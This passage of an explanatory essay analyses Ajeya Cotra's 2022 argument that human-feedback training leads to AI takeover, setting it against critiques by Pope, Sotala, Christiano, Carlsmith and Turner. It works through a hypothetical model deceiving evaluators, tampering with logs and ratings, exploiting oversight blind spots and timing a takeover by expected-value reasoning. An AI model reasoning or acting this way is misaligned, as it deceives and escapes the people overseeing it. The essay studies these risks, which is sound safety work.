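# Why Cotra's 2022 AI takeover argument does not rest on the evolution analogy

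## The argument from human feedback to takeover

The evolution analogy is an argument that training an AI towards one goal could produce an AI with another. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet it produced creatures who mostly want other things, such as tasty food, sex and friends. When humans grew clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not make it their goal, and they invented condoms to avoid it. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls this the "central analogy" for his expectation that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations but its good behaviour will not. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the same comparison in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, to argue that training a system hard on an exact target does not make that target the system's own goal. Their more recent version,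 in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with squirrels that hoard nuts because they want to hoard nuts, and compares AI developers to natural selection.

In July 2022 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra reached a similar worry by a different route in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. (Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different world through an explosion of research.) She asked which behaviour would score best during training. She argued that this behaviour includes some deception, and that it leads to a takeover once humans have lost control of what the AI is doing.

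### Reward and human feedback

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers. Researchers give the model a task, it produces some output, and gradient descent changes the numbers slightly so that the model does a little better on that example. After enough repetitions, the model is very good, on average, at the kinds of task it was trained on. In reinforcement learning, "better" means the model's behaviour gets a higher score, called the reward. The reward can come from a person's rating, a game's scoreboard or another program.

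Training runs in episodes, long strings of steps in which the model observes something, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. Training increases the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Cotra calls this total "reward".

Human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT, is Cotra's name for using human feedback to train one powerful model on many hard tasks at once. The model first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person at a computer would do next, and then trains by reinforcement learning. In one episode it might get an olympiad mathematics problem and earn more reward for a quick and correct answer. In another it might write a piece of software, with a reward that depends on how fast the code runs,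 how many bugs it has and what reviewers think of the style. In some games the model gets a chance to cheat unnoticed, and earns much less for winning that way than for losing honestly. People do not score everything by hand. They may rely on the points in a game, much as a boss relies on sales figures when judging an employee. Cotra treats HFDT as the baseline because AI companies already used all of its techniques in 2022 and only had to apply them to a bigger model and harder, more varied tasks.

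### Alex, Magma and three assumptions

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do whatever a scientist can do at a computer. She assumes that companies like Magma try to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined ("racing forward"). She also assumes that larger models trained on harder tasks using human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) eventually do frontier research on their own, with no change in the basic method ("HFDT scales far"). Finally, she assumes that companies work hard to make their models behave well day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover ("naive safety effort").

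Cotra thinks the assumption about HFDT is plausible enough to examine, though she does not defend it. She adopts the other two without believing them. In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of takeover soon turn to how people would react to warning signs, or whether anybody would build such a system at all. Fixing the answers to those questions lets her ask what happens if nobody does anything special. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky was to relax the assumptions in later posts. Still, she does not think the two assumptions are far-fetched. She expects that if enormously powerful systems can be built, someone will race to build them, and the least cautious competitors may then make the naive safety effort the standard in practice.

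The story is also simpler than what Cotra expected to happen. Alex is trained in one giant run and deployed at a definite moment, whereas she mainly expected years of gradual improvement across many specialised models. She wrote that transformative AI could plausibly arrive in 15 to 30 years, with more than a 5% chance of it arriving within ten. Those estimates are now out of date. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that AI already seemed to have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The argument about reward does not depend on when transformative AI arrives.

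### Why plain honesty earns less

None of the five steps in Cotra's own summary of the story mentions evolution. She starts from the premises that Magma trains Alex by HFDT to be competent and to behave acceptably, and that this training makes Alex a capable, creative planner. She supports the second premise by arguing that varied tasks and high standards leave little room for shortcuts. A model that only has to predict wedding announcements can memorise them, but memorising won't work for a model that has to predict every kind of text very accurately, so it does better by learning how cause and effect work and how people think. Magma also chooses tasks that require long-range planning, because planning makes Alex useful for research.

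The next step is situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is, how it came to be trained and who controls it. A computer-controlled character in a video game has none. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a little of the relevant knowledge but could not consistently predict text describing its own design. Dogs seem to grasp that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Cotra expects Alex to have far more situational awareness than any of these, close to that of a law-firm associate who knows that how much they drink at happy hour affects whether they make partner. She reasons that evaluators want a helpful assistant, so they will probably tell Alex that it is a machine learning model. Magma also wants Alex to do machine learning research, which requires a thorough knowledge of how companies train models. Alex can learn about its situation by reading too, and withholding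 all this information would make it much less useful as a product.

A model that knows how its evaluators award points can work out what would earn the most in each episode. Usually that is doing the task well, but sometimes dishonesty earns more. Cotra calls exploiting this "playing the training game", which means making behaviour look as desirable as possible to the evaluators, and knowingly going against their intent when that earns more reward.

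Her clearest case is an evaluator who holds a false belief. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, an Alex that worked out heliocentrism, the Big Bang or natural selection would probably have received more reward for lying about the discovery, or at least fudging it, than for announcing it. Natural selection enters this stage of the argument only as a truth that evaluators would have punished. She adds that it would be very surprising if the people choosing Magma's feedback had no comparable errors. Alex could also gain by seeming kinder, more hardworking or more politically congenial than it is, much as baristas get bigger tips by being more charming. And because people underrate rare disasters, Alex could gain by making Magma's supply chain run more smoothly day to day while leaving it more fragile in a crisis.

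In the comments under *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a reader more or less questioned whether such chances would come up often. Cotra replied that in basically every complex episode a model could do a little better by thinking explicitly about the reward and being slightly less than forthright. The post's *Appendices* add some blatant possibilities, such as editing the logs that evaluators read or altering the rating software so that a thumbs-down registers as a thumbs-up. She considers these more speculative because Magma would punish them heavily if it found out.

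This part of the argument uses comparisons with people who respond to incentives, including taxpayers hunting for loopholes, office politicians, researchers who massage their data, and spies. Although evolution produced these people, the comparisons depend on how they act when they understand rules that someone else has set. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay makes nearly the same point in a separate list item that doesn't mention evolution. Human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so a system that learns faithfully from their ratings learns the errors too. Rejecting the evolution analogy entirely would still leave this point unanswered.

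### Better tests and a worked example

Magma would notice some of the bad behaviour and train against it. Its researchers would write new test cases, instruct evaluators to penalise deception more heavily, retrain Alex and check whether the problem came back. Cotra expects this to work very well on anything people can see and test for. Alex would stop producing prejudiced speech and deleting customers' code, and would eventually pass every safety test Magma could devise. Cotra claims that these measures "change the nature of the game" without ending it.

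Magma could have better-informed people judge how Alex treats less-informed ones, and give Alex a lower score for flattering a flat-earther. Alex would learn to stop flattering flat-earthers. But it would also understand that Magma cannot supply ever wiser judges, so it could act as though the best available panel were always watching and still exploit that panel's blind spots. Magma could also stage temptations, letting Alex find an apparent security hole and penalising it for using the hole. This would help by making Alex warier of apparent opportunities. But if Alex found a flaw that it could recognise only through knowledge that no engineer at Magma has, it could be fairly confident that the flaw was not a trap.

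To see where the gap comes from, suppose training consists of 100 episodes, each worth one point. In 95 of them the evaluators judge correctly, and good honest work gets the point. In the other five they hold a false belief and give the point only to an answer that agrees with it. A policy (a model's whole pattern of behaviour) of plain honesty scores 95. A policy of playing the training game does the same thing in the 95 episodes, tells the evaluators what they already believe in the other five, and scores 100. If Magma hires better evaluators who go wrong in only one episode, the scores become 99 and 100. With $e$ exploitable errors, honesty scores $100 - e$ and the training game scores 100, so honesty ties at $e = 0$ and scores lower for any larger $e$.

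Only errors that Alex can recognise count towards $e$. If evaluators err at random, Alex cannot target those errors, and it would lose points if it guessed wrongly what the evaluators believe. If the honest policy and the training game tie, the scores do not lead training to favour the honest policy. Cotra suspects that the training game would still be more likely in that case, but says that defending this is beyond the scope of her post.

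The example leaves out whether gradient descent would find the policy that earns 100. Cotra also treats this as a separate question. She explains in a footnote that by "incentivized" she means only that Alex would get more reward for playing the training game than for behaving in other ways. She believes training would find this behaviour. She argues that gradient descent may fall short of the best score in many strange ways, but probably not in the particular ways most convenient for humans.

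Some researchers disagree with Cotra. Some suggest that telling the truth comes more naturally to a model than lying, and part of her reply, in a footnote, concerns human evolutionary history. Others suggest that if Alex's crude tricks keep failing early in training, it will develop a lasting distaste for tricks, like the many children who learn not to steal and never start again. She doubts that the distaste would survive steady rewards for deception. She also does not think the comparison with a child fits, since Alex will have absorbed a huge amount about the world before reinforcement learning begins, quite possibly including how reward works. Others point out that gradient descent has repeatedly generalised better than theory predicted. Cotra reads that record as evidence that gradient descent produces models which get high reward, and her concern is with cases where high reward and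 good behaviour differ. Her replies are reasonable, but they are judgements about how training will go. Five points in a hundred is a real difference, but whether it is enough to shift a model out of its existing habits is an empirical question.

### From the lab to takeover

None of this is catastrophic in the lab. Students, consultants and advertisers shade the truth all the time without causing a catastrophe. The danger arises when Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies work much faster than people and use some of their results to improve and multiply themselves. Cotra compares Magma's staff, who soon fall behind, to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff keep sending rewards, but they base them on crude evidence, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

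Suppose Alex keeps making creative plans to maximise reward, as it learned to do. If it had permanent control over its own rewards, it could set them to the maximum. Under human control it can never get the maximum all the time, because training works only if better results bring more reward than worse ones. So Alex has a reason to seize control if it expects to succeed.

Suppose, using a second set of invented numbers, that Alex gets a reward of 90 for continuing to play along, 100 for a successful takeover and 0 for a failed one. If $p$ is the chance of success, an attempt has the higher expected reward when $100p > 90$, that is, when $p$ is above 0.9. While humans are firmly in charge, $p$ is close to zero and Alex behaves. As the copies of Alex gain the advantage, $p$ rises. Now suppose Magma catches an early attempt and responds with a heavy penalty, so that failure yields $-100$. The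 condition becomes $100p - 100(1-p) > 90$, which raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, so Alex waits for better odds. This is why Cotra warns that punishing the early signs would probably select for patience.

In machine learning, a model generalises well when it keeps doing in new conditions what it learned to do in training. Cotra stresses that takeover is a case of generalising well. Alex is dangerous because it keeps tracking the target, which is almost the opposite of the evolution analogy, where the danger is that the creature stops tracking the target once its circumstances change. This is also why she does not expect larger models to solve the problem by themselves. Better generalisation helps prevent racist remarks, since a model that learns to avoid them in one setting also avoids them in others, but it makes the risk of takeover worse.

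The argument so far assumes that Alex seeks reward. Whether a trained model would come to have reward as a goal is disputed, and Cotra's conclusion does not depend on it. She finds it very plausible that Alex would instead have a mix of other motives, rooted in its training but not aimed at reward. Here she briefly compares Alex's relation to reward with humans' relation to genetic fitness. If Alex has such motives, Magma is trying to keep power over something like an advanced alien species, using rewards meant to reshape the aliens for human benefit. Whatever the aliens want, they can probably get more of it once humans no longer control them, so this case also ends in an attempted takeover.

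An Alex that wants to help people would be an exception. Cotra grants that this is possible, and that a drive to help has a head start over a random goal because it would have earned reward early in training. But a helpful Alex that was always straightforward would have scored lower than one that played the training game, so gradient descent would have pushed it away from the goal, or at least from acting on it. To keep the goal, it would have had to behave just as a reward maximiser would. Curiosity, or a drive to finish tasks quickly, would also have earned reward early and could lead to the same behaviour in the lab, so Magma could not tell from the scores which drive Alex had. Nor is Cotra reassured that most humans have scruples about violence, because people whose lives were wholly controlled by a group that did not share their values would not need to be psychopaths to rebel.

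### The scope of the claim and what would change her mind

Cotra calls her claim narrow but strong. If companies race to scale up baseline HFDT, with only the safety work needed to make models behave well in everyday use, she expects a takeover, though she said she was not confident even of this. She does not say that avoiding a takeover is inherently very hard. Her claim also excludes methods beyond the baseline, such as feedback on a model's internal workings, or forms of AI-assisted oversight that reliably keep pace with the model. In the comments she put her overall probability of doom from AI at something like 25%, well below the probability she gives if the scenario's assumptions hold. She also accepted that more careful work would shrink the gap between honest and dishonest policies, and that together with other advances it might get gradient descent to favour honesty overall.

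According to the *Appendices*, Cotra would change her mind mainly if someone found a flaw in the reasoning. A strong argument that good behaviour is especially natural for gradient descent would count, if the effect were large enough to outweigh the extra reward for playing the training game. So would a strong argument that Alex would carry habits, rather than goals, from the lab into deployment.

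She found it harder to name an experiment, because models in 2022 lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She compared testing them to aliens studying mice to learn whether the humans on an approaching spaceship intended conquest. That obstacle has since shrunk. By September 2026, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, she had co-written an investigation of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents behaved and reasoned when it hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

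Cotra described one kind of result that would shift her view. Researchers first show that a model can recognise red. They then reward it for approaching red objects, but predict beforehand that it will approach purple ones instead, because purple-seeking is a more natural result of gradient descent, and the prediction comes true. She wanted many such successes, across different domains. She reasoned that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a specific way in which gradient descent falls short of the highest reward, and should be able to show that knowledge elsewhere. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, which is fair only if reward-maximising behaviour is the right default to expect from training.

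## Human desires and genetic fitness

Cotra applies the evolution analogy to an AI's goals only once in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, in half a sentence. By then she has argued that a reward-seeking Alex would try to take over, and is considering an Alex that wants something else. She imagines "a complex alien psychology", with motives that developed chaotically during training and may look nothing like a desire for reward. She compares this to how natural selection favoured genetic fitness (success in passing on genes, including through relatives), but humans ended up wanting sex, companionship, money and prestige.

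Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison as evidence that training will go wrong, while Cotra uses it to fill in a fallback case for readers who doubt that Alex would seek reward. We can test how much the fallback depends on evolution by deleting the half-sentence that makes the comparison and seeing what is left.

### The argument without the comparison

The remaining argument is about control. Whatever the copies of Alex want, they can probably get more of it if Magma cannot retrain or delete them. Readers don't need to know about natural selection to follow this argument.

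The premise that Alex has motives other than reward does need support, because it is a claim about how training turns out. Cotra supplies the support separately, by arguing that many different goals would produce the same behaviour in the lab. Imagine three versions of Alex. One wants to help people, another wants to discover all the secrets of the universe, and the last wants to make as many paperclips as possible. All three know that Magma retrains models that score badly. Cotra points out in a footnote that a model with a goal reaching beyond the current episode has reason to score as high as it can, because a high score makes it more likely that the future contains models like it. So in the earlier example of 100 episodes, all three play the training game and get full marks:

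$$J(\text{help}) = J(\text{discover}) = J(\text{paperclips}) = 100,$$

where $J$ is the total reward that a model with a given goal earns. The scores cannot favour one goal over another. That doesn't make the goals equally likely, since gradient descent may form some goals more readily than others. Cotra thinks it would be a brittle bet, and probably a losing one, to assume that this tendency favours humans.

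The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Cotra's acknowledgements name as the biggest influence on her views on alignment, holds much the same view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that training an AI to maximise reward does not generally make it motivated by reward. He also agrees that, at some level of capability, a very wide range of motives would lead to high-scoring behaviour, because scoring well preserves an AI's influence over the world. But in the same post he calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning. He therefore accepts the claim Cotra's fallback depends on while giving little weight to the comparison with evolution.

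Removing the evolution analogy exposes a weak point in Cotra's argument, but the analogy never supported that point. If Alex, the model in Cotra's scenario, cares only about finishing its current task, it has little use for lasting freedom. One reader commented that training would more easily produce models that care about near-term results. Cotra replied that companies would probably keep revising the reward for an episode as they learned how its results turned out, which would favour models that look further ahead. This seems plausible for business advice, which can take months to prove good or bad. It is less convincing for a mathematics problem, where there is no reason to revise the reward once someone has checked the answer.

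### Benevolent motives

A sincere wish to help people would be an exception, but Cotra doubts that it would survive training, because acting on it openly would sometimes reduce reward. In the comments, she ranks drives by how reliably they lead to reward. The drive for the final reward is at the top, along with any long-term goal that makes Alex pursue reward as a means. Drives that usually lead to reward come next, and helping humans may be one of them. Drives that help only in some situations rank lower, and drives that hinder it rank last. When two drives conflict, the higher one overrides the lower because it leads to reward more reliably. Cotra still expects the psychology of the first transformative systems to be messy, but she expects honesty to play a smaller part in it than the drives at the top.

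A reader called Not Relevant disputed this, arguing that the habits that earned Alex rewards early on should keep working fairly well after Alex understands its situation, so there would be little pressure to replace them. The reader also split helpfulness into smaller aims, such as being polite, not hurting anyone, and telling Stalinists the truth about what Stalin did, and argued that human feedback might well spoil the last of these but leave the others intact.

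The second point is strong, because if an aim such as not hurting anyone never lowers Alex's score in the lab, gradient descent has no tendency to remove it. But Magma could not tell from the scores whether Alex held the aim for its own sake or behaved harmlessly because harmless behaviour scored well. This dispute is about how often good conduct and high reward conflict, and how strongly training responds when they do, so evolution has no bearing on it.

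### What the analogy adds

The comparison with human desires may still make the fallback easier to believe. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who want many other things. A reader who finds the comparison convincing will think Alex is more likely to end up with motives other than reward.

Whether that matters for the conclusion depends on the alternatives. Let $q$ be the chance that Alex seeks reward, $m$ the chance that it has other motives that human control frustrates, and $h$ the chance that it sincerely wants to help and leaves people in charge, with $q + m + h = 1$. If the chances of a takeover in these cases are, say, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the overall chance is

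$$0.9q + 0.8m.$$

With the made-up values $q = 0.4$, $m = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$, the chance of a takeover is 0.76. If a critic discredits the evolution analogy, a reader might move 0.4 out of $m$. The chance of a takeover then rises to 0.80 if all of that 0.4 goes to reward seeking, and falls to 0.44 if it all goes to sincere helpfulness. So the critic also has to establish where that probability should go. If training reliably produces what it selects for, and it selects for reward, then discrediting the analogy strengthens the first branch of Cotra's argument. The criticism weakens her argument only if human feedback selects for real helpfulness, and she thinks it does not quite do so, because honest behaviour does not always earn the highest reward.

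### Evolution and lifetime learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects that natural selection and AI training have different structures. The "sharp left turn", which Soares predicts, is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that its good behaviour does not survive. Natural selection makes small changes to genes once a generation. In between, each brain learns from its own experience. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and most of what it has learned disappears when the person dies. Natural selection thus shapes the learning process but does not supervise what a brain learns during its lifetime. Pope thinks this predictably produces a wide gap between human values and genetic fitness. AI developers do not leave learning unsupervised in this way, because gradient descent directly adjusts the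 network that acts.

He also denies that modern humans show how a trained system behaves in a new environment, because nobody grew up as a prehistoric forager and then moved to a modern city. People born into the modern world do all their learning there, so in machine learning terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs.

These are good reasons to distrust the comparison with human desires, but they barely affect the rest of Cotra's argument. She already describes gradient descent as acting on Alex directly. Alex also remains one continuing system as it moves from the lab into deployment, and Magma keeps training it on what its copies do there. In Cotra's appendix on Alex's possible design, Alex does have something a little like a lifetime. Its memory starts out blank in each episode, which Cotra compares to the birth of a clone with "genetic predispositions" but no experience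 of its own. An episode could last millions of steps, so this version of Alex might learn a lot between adjustments to its network. But Magma still scores every episode, and Cotra says her main points don't depend on the details of the design.

Pope is optimistic partly because he expects today's alignment techniques to carry over to new model designs with ordinary engineering work. Cotra could agree, since she expects Magma's techniques to keep removing every fault that people can see. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that evolution could not punish a taste for ice cream, because our ancestors had no ice cream, whereas developers can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want. Such penalties help when developers recognise the bad behaviour, but they backfire when an evaluator holds a false belief and penalises the model for telling the truth.

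In a later comment, Pope said that he also rejects attempts to "rescue" evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development. That would rule out Cotra's half-sentence about evolution, but her argument works without it.

### What natural selection selects for

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that natural selection was optimising humans for genetic fitness. Dark peppered moths became common when soot blackened English cities, because birds found them harder to see, and light moths took over again when the air cleared. Selection favoured one colour and then the other, and "fitness" describes how strongly it did so each time. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the wider debate, responds to Sotala's post among others.

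Sotala gives the example of a breeder who starts with 100 moths and prefers light ones. In the next generation, the gene variant for lightness goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of $5400/120 = 45$, while the variant for darkness goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness values only measure how much of an advantage lightness had. On this view, humans have not strayed far from what selection favoured, since most people still want children and look after them. Contraception did not suddenly break the link between sex and surviving offspring either, because foragers were limiting their families by infanticide long before. Sotala concludes that an AI whose trainers always select for the same thing might stick to it more reliably than humans have.

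A commenter defended the analogy, arguing that dark moths spread when they survived and reproduced better, so survival and reproduction come closer to being evolution's target than any colour does. The commenter added that demands can also shift when an AI is trained. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, might learn a tactic that beats weak opponents and drop it once they learn the counter. The commenter agreed that human drives have stayed much the same, but thought the problem was that old drives have different consequences in new conditions. Sotala accepted that, but not the stronger claim that an AI's behaviour will by default end up unrecognisably far from its intended goal. The commenter thought the weaker claim was enough, because an abstract drive can lead to unprecedented acts. For example, humans never evolved a drive to eradicate smallpox, but curiosity, altruism and the fear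 of death eventually led them to do it.

Cotra needs only the modest version, which she can support without appealing to biology. Alex can have the same motives in deployment as in the lab and still act very differently, because a takeover that would fail in the lab might succeed in deployment.

Sotala's argument can also support Cotra's. If reward, like fitness, only measures how strongly training favours a trait, the next question is which traits human feedback favours. It surely favours competence and courtesy, along with telling evaluators what they want to hear when they are wrong and Alex knows it. An AI that kept the traits its training favoured would keep that one too. Sotala's hopeful conclusion concerns an AI trained only on human values, and Cotra doubts that ordinary human feedback amounts to such training.

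### Breeding as a closer comparison

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because people can deliberately shape how they train an AI. He draws a different and much more tentative conclusion from it. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully and continuously, it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports his similar view that people could breed friendly, docile animals somewhat smarter than humans.

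The comparison to selective breeding comes closer to Cotra's argument than the other criticisms do, since Magma is a kind of breeder that chooses the tasks and decides what counts as good behaviour. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. People who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, because they were choosing by looks. Unlike a dog, Alex can predict which behaviour will be selected, so selecting the friendliest-looking behaviour could favour models that are good at looking friendly. Gradient descent is also far more precise than breeding. That precision helps when the feedback is right, but when the feedback is wrong, the model learns the evaluators' mistakes more exactly.

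In Christiano's hopeful case, unlike at Magma, the supervision also improves along with the creatures, because the breeders are the smartest of the friendly humans at each stage. He writes in the same post that he is most optimistic about training in which the reward function gets smarter in parallel with the AI. Cotra's baseline excludes oversight that reliably keeps pace with the model, though she agrees that it could be safer. They could both be right, because breeding could work well under supervision that keeps up and fail under the naive safety effort that Cotra assumes.

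### Human-like motives from human text

In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a newer reason to doubt that Alex's motives would be alien. Developers begin by training a model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to understand ideas such as helpfulness and honesty very early. Natural selection could not have made humans care about genetic fitness as such, because humans had no concept of it until recently. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand honesty without caring about it. He argues only that having the concept so early makes the concept more likely to shape the model's motives.

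He also points out that fairly basic training has easily produced good behaviour, including in situations somewhat unlike those in training. He thinks people who count strange AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should count the good behaviour too. When he wrote, models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for reasons a human could recognise, such as finishing a task, though he warned that this could change fast.

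Cotra's post came out before Carlsmith's essay and so doesn't respond to it, but she would probably say that a model also learns about reward from the same reading. She expects Alex to begin reinforcement learning with a good grasp of the concept, having read so many papers about it, and thinks it might start maximising reward almost at once. If Alex has concepts of both honesty and reward, the feedback strengthens both when they agree, but favours the pursuit of reward when they differ. On this inferred reply, human text makes helpful motives more available without making them the highest-scoring ones. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how far a small difference in score can override concepts the model had from the start.

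Carlsmith does not rest his case on human-like motives. He finds it quite plausible that the motives of powerful AIs will remain strange, and argues that strange motives need not be fatal. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes odd mistakes that no person would make. Similarly, an AI's long-term goals need not be exactly right if it has a strong aversion to the act of seizing power. The earlier takeover example shows how this could work. There Alex got 90 for playing along, 100 for a successful takeover and 0 for a failed one. Suppose it also attaches a cost $c$ to any attempt, whether or not it succeeds. It now attempts a takeover only if

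$$100p - c > 90,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. If $c$ is 10 or more, the condition fails even when success is certain.

This is a more serious challenge to Cotra's fallback than the dispute about evolution, because on this view Alex could have alien goals and still leave humans in charge. Her post partly answers it. She accepts that Alex might have moral rules, and might try to limit the collateral damage of a takeover. But she thinks a rule that left humans fully in control would have to be extreme, more like Stockholm syndrome than ordinary decency. In the example, if a takeover were worth 1,000 to Alex instead of 100, $c$ would have to be at least 910 to rule it out. Carlsmith is more hopeful that developers can instil such an aversion, especially in AIs of intermediate ability. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn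 down power over humans.

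## Whether lying would be hard for an AI

In a footnote to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra uses human evolutionary history as a reason to think an AI might differ from humans in not finding lying difficult. Evolution has a different role here than in her half-sentence about desires, where she compares AI to humans.

The footnote is part of Cotra's reply to an argument she had heard from optimists. They suspect that gradient descent would more easily find a model that says what it believes than one that believes one thing and says another. People find elaborate lies tiring to keep up, and often deceive themselves while deceiving others. If lying is a similar burden for an AI, training might produce an honest model even though a dishonest one would score slightly higher.

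Cotra's main reply is that lying would benefit an AI too much for the slightly greater simplicity of honesty to outweigh it. Most people are rarely in situations where they can expect to gain a great deal by lying. When they are, they often lie even though it is hard, as undercover agents do when their lives depend on it.

Cotra grants that if honesty earned almost as much reward as playing the training game, its naturalness could possibly decide the matter, "though far from certain". In a footnote to those words, she attributes the human difficulty with lying to a specific evolutionary history and says that Alex's design and training wouldn't necessarily recreate the same pressures. She concedes that they plausibly would, especially since Magma would be trying to encourage honesty.

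The earlier example of 100 episodes shows how little depends on the footnote. Honesty scored $100 - e$, where $e$ is the number of evaluator errors that Alex can exploit, and the training game scored 100. Suppose that keeping up a false front makes the training game harder for gradient descent to find, and that this counts against it as much as losing $k$ points. Training then favours honesty when

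$$100 - e > 100 - k, \quad \text{that is, when } e < k.$$

If $k$ is 2, honesty scores lower than lying when there are five exploitable errors (95 against 98) and higher when there is only one (99 against 98). Human evolution is at most evidence about the size of $k$, while Cotra's main reply is that $e$ is large. Her argument still needs $k$ to be fairly small, since honesty would score higher in both cases if $k$ were 10. But $k$ could be small for reasons unrelated to evolution.

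### Turner's objections

In the comments under *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner criticised the footnote. He took Cotra to mean that selection against lying had made lying hard for humans, so an AI that never went through such selection would probably find it easy. He thought this reasoning contained two mistakes.

Selection can favour one version of a gene over another, but Turner doubted that it acts as directly on a trait like finding lying hard. He thought such traits probably come from much more general features of the brain, such as how it learns and what its fairly unspecific reward circuitry responds to. A child's genes are in place long before the child has any idea what a lie is, so it is hard to see how they could contain anything tied specifically to that idea.

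Turner's other objection was that a person's genome basically "screens off" evolution's influence on how that person thinks. One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more about the outcome. Suppose a baker spends forty years perfecting a cake recipe. If a stranger writes down exactly the same recipe by accident, the two cakes will taste the same, so anyone who has the recipe can ignore the forty years. Similarly, if $L$ is the fact that someone finds lying hard, $G$ is their genome and $E$ is the evolutionary history behind it, then

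$$P(L \mid G, E) = P(L \mid G).$$

When someone is reluctant to lie, the reluctance comes from a brain that has been learning since birth. Evolution acted earlier, through the genome, which only set up how that brain learns. Turner therefore wanted to know what happens during a person's life to make lying hard, and whether the same thing would happen in an AI.

He added that an AI might come to find lying hard in some way that humans don't. The absence of the human cause doesn't rule this out, because something else could make lying hard for an AI, just as rain can wet the pavement when the sprinkler is off.

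Cotra replied that she had not been trying to explain the mechanism that makes lying hard for humans. She said she should have written "evolutionary, cultural, and individual history", and had used "evolution" as shorthand because the difficulty seems common to various cultures. She did not think that evolution had directly bred genes against lying into people, any more than it had bred genes for honouring the dead. She argued that AIs come out of a very different process from humans, so the human difficulty with lying is "pretty weak evidence" that AI will find it hard by default. She agreed that research on the human brain could inspire work on AI honesty, but was somewhat pessimistic about this.

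Turner is right that "evolution caused it" explains very little, and Cotra's argument doesn't need the phrase. But origins can still be evidence despite Turner's point about screening off, because nobody can yet work out from a genome how hard its owner will find lying. Someone who hasn't seen the baker's recipe learns something from hearing that the baker spent years cutting down the sugar. Similarly, knowing that humans and AIs have very different origins is some reason not to assume that they share a trait, though it is no reason to assume that an AI will find lying easy.

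### The effort of lying

Psychologists have a possible answer to Turner's question about what makes lying hard. A person telling the truth only has to recall it, but a liar also has to hold it back, try to seem honest, and watch whether the listener believes the story. People also take longer to respond when they lie. Some of this work seems to be part of lying itself, so it might burden an AI too, whatever the AI's origins.

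In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar burden in AI. They gave three language models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care what is true. They counted the reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates while working towards its answer. All three models used more reasoning tokens as liars than as truth-tellers.

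This fits the optimists' suspicion, but the bullshitters also used more tokens than the truth-tellers. Morales and colleagues had predicted that the bullshitters would use the fewest, since they have no truth to hold back. The extra reasoning may therefore come partly from following a strange instruction rather than from deceiving anyone.

A model that lies on instruction may also differ from one that lies spontaneously. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of lying in one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For each kind, Luikham found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates deceptive answers from honest ones. The two directions had a similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Results about instructed lies may therefore apply only partly to spontaneous ones.

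Even if lying takes more reasoning, that discourages it only if the extra reasoning reduces Alex's reward. Magma rewards speed on some of Alex's tasks, so taking longer to lie might reduce its reward slightly on those. On a long research project, a few more lines of reasoning would hardly matter.

Some of Cotra's readers doubted that humans find lying hard. One mostly accepted the "elephant in the brain" hypothesis, which holds that people lie all the time but think of themselves as honest because they consciously believe their own justifications. Another reported finding lying easy and natural except when unsure of getting away with it, and claimed to be more honest than the median person. If these readers are right, the optimists can no longer use the analogy with humans, but Cotra's argument is unaffected, because she mentioned the human difficulty only to say that it might not transfer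 to AI. The second reader also seems similar to Alex, since the risk of getting caught deters both of them more than the effort of lying does.

### Theft and psychopathy

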